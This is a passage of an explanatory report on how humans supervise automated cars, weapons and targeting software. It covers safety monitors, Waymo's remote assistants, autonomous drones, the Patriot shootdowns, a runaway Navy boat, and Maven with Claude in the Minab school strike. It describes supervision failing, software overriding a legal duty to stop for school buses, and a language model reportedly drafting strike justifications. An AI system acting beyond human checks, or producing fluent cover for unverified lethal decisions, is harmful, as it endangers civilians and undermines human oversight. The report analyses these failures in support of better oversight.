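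By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure drivers' attention, and the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on the remedy's effectiveness. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes for which federal filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged. The public versions of the filings are redacted, and an engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash.

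FSD, Tesla's newer system, depends on drivers in the same way. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that many drivers in the accidents behind NHTSA's inquiry into FSD's traffic violations said their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically. Both statements may be true, because drivers can know they are responsible and still need several seconds to respond.

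A camera that watches the driver's eyes is a stronger check than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it can also fail. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes that killed three people in 2024. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In each crash, a Ford travelling at more than 115 km/h at night ran into stationary vehicles, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

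In the San Antonio crash, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen. Ford's software timed each look away from the road, but even a brief glance ahead reset the timer, so a long series of distractions might never trigger an alert. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. That driver was also impaired and driving at about 116 km/h in a 72 km/h zone, so better monitoring alone might not have saved the two people who died. In both crashes, the driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles at the last moment. This suggests an alert driver could still have reacted, though one of the cars that swerved then hit the roadside barriers.

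### Safety monitors and the Avride crashes

Safety monitors are paid to watch the road and know they are supervising unfinished software, but the operator in the Tempe crash had looked away. Even monitors who are watching can fail if the error develops too quickly.

Avride develops automated cars and offers rides in Dallas through Uber. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, which had caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Every car had an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) draws on videos of all the crashes, which show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

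*Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports that only one of the crash reports mentions a monitor trying to intervene. The true number could be higher, because a short report may leave out a late movement of the wheel. Crash reports also leave out the crashes that monitors prevented. If Avride's monitors had stopped 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres and missed 16, they would have caught more than 98 per cent of them, but if they had stopped only four, they would have caught 20 per cent. The 16 crashes are compatible with either figure. To estimate the actual rate, an investigator would need the company's records of takeovers and near misses, and would have to judge what would have happened without each takeover.

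The monitor's task is especially hard in a lane change. If two cars in neighbouring lanes are 1.5 metres apart and one starts to drift towards the other at 1 metre per second, the monitor has 1.5 seconds before they touch, which is less than the average takeover time in Zhang's review. An indicator light does not help much, because it also comes on before every normal lane change. Taking over whenever it comes on would prevent the car from driving itself, but waiting for clear evidence of an error may leave no time to correct it.

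Avride's own account supports this explanation. In August it recalled the software in 223 cars. According to its filing, reproduced in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", which could leave the monitor too little time to prevent a collision. Avride had already restricted lane changes through updates between January and April, before the federal investigation opened. A further update, which had reached 60 per cent of the fleet by 8 August, warns the monitor of a possible collision.

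The new warning may add some time, but it depends on the software recognising a conflict that its planner has failed to avoid. The recall also covers only sideways manoeuvres. It does not address the crashes in which cars failed to slow for traffic or hit stationary objects. (Avride's filing refers to 21 incidents where the agency counts 16 crashes, and does not explain the difference.)

Earlier national data suggest that Avride's pattern was unusual. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analyses crash reports for automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. When a monitor was aboard and the software was driving, 30 automated cars were in sideswipes with a vehicle going the same way, and the other vehicle struck the automated car in 29 of these. When the monitor had deliberately taken over shortly before the crash, the automated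 car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24. Taking over may have caused some of those collisions, but monitors also tend to take over when a situation is already going wrong, and the agency draws no safety conclusions from the numbers.

Espeland also reports that 5 per cent of the reported crashes of light automated vehicles in 2021 involved a car with no safety driver aboard. By the first half of 2025 the share was 89 per cent, largely because companies were driving many more kilometres without one. Tesla planned to begin production of its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use, in April 2026, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

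### Remote assistants and the school buses

Remote assistants do not normally steer or brake. The car has to handle emergencies by itself, because an assistant needs time to view the images, understand the scene and reply. In January 2026 a child ran into the road between queued cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. After the collision, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

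Remote assistance should work much better for a stopped school bus, because the car can wait for an answer without moving. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's problems with this rule began in its software.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued down the road past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

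Waymo traced many of the violations to a conflict between the rule to stop for school buses and a rule not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car that had seen a school bus and correctly stopped sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains this explanation and Waymo's chronology. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

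By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

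A week later, on 1 December, another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding. The bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the district said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo*. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service at school times because it considered its recent changes sufficient.

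The August release probably did not cause every violation. Atlanta's schools reported six violations beginning in May, three months before the release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). By 5 December the two districts had counted 26 violations between them, but in its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the defect. Some of the other violations may not have led to a citation, and some may have had another cause.

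On the morning of 12 January 2026, the software driving an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No" after a fourth car had driven past. The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

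This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not name a cause. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet went further than the evidence in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not established what the assistant could see, how clear the images were or how long the reply took. Those details would help show whether the assistant was careless or the task was poorly designed.

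The way a company combines the software's and the assistant's judgments also matters. Suppose that in difficult cases the software mistakes an active school bus for an inactive one 5 per cent of the time, and an assistant does so 2 per cent of the time. If the assistant decides, the car wrongly drives on in 2 per cent of these cases. If the car moves only when both judge the bus inactive, and their errors are independent, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent. It would be higher if they share some errors, as they may when the assistant relies on the car's cameras. Requiring agreement also makes cars wait longer behind inactive buses.

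NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

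Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. Waymo found the first known case of the August defect through its own monitoring, without a citation. The later incidents do not prove that the fix failed, either. The fix stopped cars from putting the bus's path ahead of the duty to wait, but it could not have prevented a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. The query is meant to determine what caused the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate.

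School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers commit most of the stop-arm violations in Austin, where the school district has reported thousands in a school year. But Waymo operates only a small share of the city's cars, so the totals cannot show which drivers are safer. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered.

### When a whole fleet needs help at once

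Human drivers make different mistakes for different reasons, but a single software release can give every car that runs it the same mistake. Waymo listed the defect in all 3,067 vehicles it recalled. The company was also able to correct them all within two weeks, which no authority could do with human drivers. But when cars share a defect, hundreds may need help in the same hour, and that may overwhelm a backup team that can easily handle one.

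On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening and resumed it the next day.

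Simple arithmetic shows how a comfortable margin can disappear. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The average number of busy assistants is

requests per hour × seconds per request / 3,600 = 500 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 4

A power cut could overwhelm a shift of 20 assistants that otherwise seems generous. Suppose it makes each moving car ask for help six times an hour. If all 1,000 cars keep moving, they send 6,000 requests an hour, but 20 assistants can answer only 2,400. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when about 400 cars are still moving and the other 600 are stopped in the street. These numbers are invented, not Waymo's, but the problem arises whenever a company plans its staffing on the assumption that cars need help independently of one another. An operator supervising several drones would face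 the same problem if jamming disrupted them all at once.

A company can employ more assistants, although most would have little to do on an ordinary day. It can also make its cars request confirmation less often, as Waymo chose to do after the power cut. Waymo said it had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but the software would then make more of the difficult decisions without anyone checking them before the car moves.

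## Weapons that select their own targets

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive instructions, unlike a Waymo car, which can wait for a remote assistant's answer before it moves. The drone's users must therefore either pick the target beforehand or leave the choice to software.

### From target profile to attack

The users of an autonomous weapon first choose its target profile, the kind of object it is to attack. For a gun that defends a ship, the profile may be a range of speeds, heights and directions in the radar data. For a drone with a camera, it is usually one or more of a learned detector's labels, such as "military truck", and a minimum confidence score.

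The users also set a search area and sometimes a time limit, then launch the weapon. A drone can navigate by satellite signals or by comparing the ground below with stored images. When it arrives, its recognition software compares the sensor readings with the profile. If several objects match, a selection rule picks one, such as the nearest or the one with the highest score. The drone then steers towards that object, corrects its course as the picture changes, and explodes on or near it. Some designs let an operator watch and call off the attack, but only while the radio link works.

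The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws a consequence from this sequence, which Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports: the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The user does control the size of the search area and the length of the search, and these matter a great deal. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide. In ten minutes it searches 3.6 square kilometres. If each square kilometre contains 50 civilian lorries, and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for military trucks, the expected number of wrong matches is

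area × lorries per square kilometre × error rate = 3.6 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.8

The drone may well attack a civilian lorry before it finds a military one. A one-minute limit cuts the expected number of such attacks to 0.18, but also makes the drone less likely to find a real target.

### Terminal guidance

A human selects the target for most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine. The operator flies the drone by video link, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software stores the marked patch of the image, looks for the best match to it in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre of the view. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues towards the same vehicle. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and soldiers call it last-mile autonomy.

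In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested such drones against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Hindustan Times reports that each drone had to lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but did not say how many there were in January.

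A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time a bystander can walk up to the vehicle, or the lock can slip to a similar-looking vehicle, and nobody can intervene if the link is down. Terminal guidance therefore has some of the dangers of an autonomous weapon. But a person looked at the vehicle less than a minute earlier and decided to attack it, and the software has to find the same object again rather than judge what kind of object it is.

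An observer on the ground could not tell the two kinds of drone apart. They can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and a software update could turn one into the other.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented mistaken attacks by a highly automated weapon happened long before modern machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft.

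On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, using criteria that covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry considered the criteria far too broad, since the relevant threat was Iraq's own weapons.

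A working transponder would have prevented the classification. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a radio query with a code, a system known as identification friend or foe, or IFF. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted code could have served as a backup, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed a friendly aircraft. (The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself.)

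The crew had about one minute to decide, and launched. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An American investigation put more weight on the failed transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be right, and together they mean that a crew could follow its rules and training and still kill two allies.

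On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). This time the software had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

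Friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, it estimated that the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms in two million observations. The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But it considered the system's largely automatic operation poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, though necessary against a heavy missile attack.

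According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but developers never fully fixed the problem and crew training did not cover it. As automation increased over 25 years, the crews gradually turned from operators into supervisors, while their training still consisted mostly of rote drills. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, but places much of the responsibility on the designers, trainers and commanders who produced it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that after the war the Army advised operating Patriot manually. Human judgement also failed in a third incident, when an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its side had mistaken for an enemy missile site.

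None of this involved machine learning. People had written Patriot's classification rules, so the inquiry could recommend narrower ones. A learned detector has no such rules to narrow, but several causes of the shootdowns also apply to it: a profile that matches friendly objects, a rare threat among thousands of harmless tracks, a known weakness that users never hear about, and a crew with a minute to overrule a system it has come to trust.

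### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had sent at least one towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

The main account is a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Investigators examined debris from this attack and others in the city and found cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. They also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the chip company Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted,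 so they could read its contents. These included terrain images for navigation and code that specified the types of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end and that its software could select a target, but weaker evidence that the software did so on this flight. Officials and experts inferred that the station's propane tanks were "most likely" the target. The code shows what the software could attack, but only a record of its detections in the last seconds could show what it had recognised when the drone hit the wall. The description of the code also comes from officials of a country at war with Russia, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses such weapons. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented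 case in which a Russian drone of this kind had killed civilians. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented because no readable computer survived.

According to The Insider, the drone missed because it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station. If so, the immediate failure was in navigation or flight control, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. The recognition software may have found the tanks correctly, or it may not have found anything yet. Nothing published suggests that it misidentified the people by the wall as a target.

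Better recognition would not have made the attack safe for civilians either. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. The people who wrote the target profile and chose the station had already decided to attack a place civilians use, and a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up a propane tank there.

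Ukraine has also run tests. According to Digital Trends, its former defence minister said that fully autonomous drones had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea without killing civilians, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

### A Navy boat out of control

A weapon can also become dangerous without selecting any target. On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats at a harbour in California. The uncrewed boats had their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off while support boats towed them out to sea. One suddenly accelerated, capsized the boat towing it and threw that boat's captain into the water.

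The fullest account is an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. The software then steered the boat to stay 80 metres away from every other object, even though it was roped to one of them. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. After the towboat capsized, the uncrewed boat turned and headed back towards it, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third pulled the towboat's captain out of the water. All this took about three minutes.

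Other sources support this account of the cause, though not in every detail. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy statement that an "inadvertent command" turned the engine on, but the Navy would not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, later said that the operator who caused the problem was not its employee, which implies that a person was responsible. A Reuters report, in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), cites an unnamed source who blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software. These explanations are compatible, because a slip started the incident, but the design let a single message remove the lock and gave the person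 in most danger no way to stop the boat.

At least at first, the boat's software seems to have followed its distance rule in a situation the rule was not intended for, although *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate the danger of a "rogue drone". The remedies were simple: a physical button to block accidental commands and a clear display of the boat's mode. They matter more now than they did in 2025, when the boats carried no live ammunition. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy drove a boat of the same type, loaded with explosives, into the side of a decommissioned warship.

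### The military case

Jamming is the most immediate argument for autonomous weapons. Along the front in Ukraine, it stops many radio-controlled drones before they reach their targets. A drone without a radio link is immune to this. It also does not give away its operator's position, which matters because drone pilots have become prime targets.

Terminal guidance already provides part of this benefit. It fails when jamming cuts the video before the operator has found a target, and it can't help with targets far beyond radio range. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that can't be jammed, so a person stays in control throughout the flight, but their range is limited by the length of the cable. Software that selects the target is therefore most needed in deep strikes and under the heaviest jamming, where operators also know least about what is on the ground.

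Speed matters most in defence against missiles. If ten missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that considers them one at a time has six seconds for each. Automatic engagement may then be the only way to save the people below. It is also easier to justify than letting a drone search a city for targets, because few civilian objects fly like a ballistic missile. The Patriot cases show, however, that a system can still misclassify a friendly aircraft.

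Some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb falls without any check on what it will hit. A drone that strikes only when it recognises a tank could save lives by comparison. The argument is much weaker if the alternative is a drone with terminal guidance, which can be just as accurate and whose target a person has seen. It also assumes that the users want to spare civilians, and precision makes it easier for users who don't to hit a propane tank.

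### The argument from unpredictability

The ICRC's objection is that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge whether an attack is lawful before knowing which object the weapon will strike, or when. This objection applies even if autonomous weapons make no more mistakes than soldiers. For each attack, the law of armed conflict requires the planners to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and to take feasible precautions. With an autonomous weapon, these judgements have to hold for everything in the search area that might match the target profile, for as long as the search lasts. A family may arrive in that time, or a soldier may surrender. If the weapon uses a learned detector, the user can't even say with confidence which objects will match.

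Gunners know where they aimed a shell and roughly when it will land, and can look at that place first, though they do not know exactly who will be standing there. The difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon shrinks if the weapon searches a small area for a few minutes, and it almost disappears for a gun that fires only at missiles approaching a ship on the open sea. The ICRC's proposals allow for this. Outlook India reports that the ICRC wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people, and strictly restrict the rest. Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for 12 years, and the United States has its own directive.

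The hard part of banning unpredictable weapons is deciding when a weapon counts as unpredictable. An army can measure how often a detector fails in its tests, but the ban would depend on how the weapon behaves in places and against deceptions that those tests left out. The proposed ban on targeting people relies less on such measurements. Image recognition can often distinguish an adult with a rifle from a small child, so in that respect Hehir, who campaigns for the Future of Life Institute, is too sweeping in claiming that autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child. But whether an adult is a combatant, a civilian guarding his farm or a soldier trying to surrender often depends on things that a camera does not record. Hehir also points out that better recognition would create another danger, because a weapon that can reliably pick out one person is well suited to assassination.

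## Software that recommends targets to humans

Officers who choose targets from a list that software helped produce can stop errors that an autonomous weapon would act on, but only if they check the list against information that was not used to produce it.

### From raw reports to a ranked list

A decision-support system first converts its inputs, such as satellite images, intercepted calls and analysts' old reports, into records in a common form, each with a location, a date and a description. The software then works out which records concern the same object, usually by comparing names, positions and times. This step, called fusion, can combine three weak clues about a rocket launcher into strong evidence, but a mistake can attach a report about one building to the building next door.

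The software then picks out candidates that suit the commander's aims, such as crippling the enemy's navy, and ranks them. A very simple ranking would multiply a target's military value by the confidence in its identification:

priority = value × confidence

Suppose software ranks targets by multiplying each target's value by the analyst's confidence in identifying it. A naval headquarters with a value of 8 out of 10, identified with 95 per cent confidence, has a priority of 7.6. Ten years later its priority is still 7.6, unless somebody has checked the site again or the formula accounts for the record's age. Real systems use more factors, which armed forces rarely publish, but any ranking that ignores age has this weakness.

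Age matters because buildings change hands. If a proportion c of sites changes use each year, the chance that a site still has its recorded use after t years is

(1 − c)^t

If 1 per cent of sites change use each year, about 90 per cent of ten-year-old records are still right. Among 300 such records, about 29 would be wrong, though not all of those sites would have become civilian. Nothing in the 29 records would look suspicious.

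For each target near the top of the list, the software may also suggest a weapon and compile a file for the reviewers. If the file labels a building a naval headquarters, an imagery specialist checks that the coordinates fall on the right building, a lawyer considers whether a naval headquarters is a lawful target and how many civilians live nearby, and a commander compares it with other targets. If the building has since become a school, all three can do their jobs properly and still approve the strike, because each relies on the label. To catch the error, someone has to check another source to see whether the label is still correct.

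### Maven and the language model inside it

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions needed. Military Times reports that a Pentagon memo in March 2026 made Maven an official programme and required all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

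Maven's modest accuracy at recognising objects in images matters most for targets that move or that nobody has found yet. The software can recommend a fixed site that is already in a database without recognising it in an image, so the accuracy of that recommendation depends on the database.

Maven also includes Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which is a learned component that produces text. Published accounts differ on what Claude does in Maven. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Military Times, it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets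 on the first day of the war with Iran. Some reporters may be treating Claude and Maven as one system.

Each of these jobs can go wrong in its own way. A summary can leave out the one sentence about a new wall. A ranking affects which files tired reviewers open first. A draft legal justification may be the most dangerous, because a model given the description "naval headquarters" can write a fluent argument for attacking one, and the result reads as if a lawyer had examined the case. No published account shows whether Claude processed the record that led to the Minab strike, or what it produced if it did.

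### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran, while classes were in session. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, based on reporting by Drop Site News. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157. Iranian state media reported 182.

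The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website. The main American targeting database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

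An analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to that database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. It dates from the 1980s, and people often have to type in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated replacement is years late. The old database also holds the military's lists of places not to strike, so one wrong classification could make a school a target and keep it off the list meant to protect it.

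Targeting officials were reportedly using seven-year-old satellite images. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that they did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images, which show that the walls and pitch were already there seven years before the strike. Either the military's images were older or less clear than the reports suggest, or they showed the walls and pitch and nobody recognised a school.

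In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first blow. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, also drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that staff had a few days to do work that had previously taken weeks or months, and in that time reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets. With Maven, they prepared target lists in minutes instead of hours. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The site still went through the usual series of human reviews.

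Target vetting, an optional process in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is, might also have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are present and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the teams that did this work by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly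 because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

### Human error and reliance on AI

Many people blamed AI within days of the strike. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that AI was not to blame, and that people had missed the changes in the satellite images or had failed to enter public information about the school into the database. Officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought ordinary human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search would have found the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

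The evidence for human error is strong. Analysts had reviewed the building repeatedly, in years when no war was imminent, and had left the wrong classification in place. But their failure explains only how the record came to be wrong. It does not explain why nobody caught the error in February. The claim that AI would have found the school also relies on a check that somebody could have built but that staff did not have. Military experts cited by Albergotti say reviewers would normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new images only after noticing something odd themselves.

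Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later gave Bloomberg a different emphasis. They cited outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the cuts to civilian protection, and added that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those staff expected the AI to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials could not say why.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to believe things about them that the contracts do not promise.

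Palantir's denial and the investigators' finding can both be true. Software can work as its contract requires while the people using it skip a check because they think the software has done it. How much blame the designers share depends on unpublished details, such as whether Maven showed the date of the last check next to each target and what users learned in training about old records. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some inconsistencies. So the check was feasible, though this does not show that Palantir had agreed to provide it.

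CNN's reporting is harder to explain as overreliance on software. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's own target-development platform contained alerts that records needed checking, and that senior commanders set them aside. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. If so, they went ahead despite the software's warnings, rather than trusting it too much.

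Both accounts may be true, since commanders could have known about alerts that never appeared on junior staff's screens. The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and a warning attached to hundreds of records would not help anyone find the site that is now a school. A check against public maps would have produced a much shorter list.

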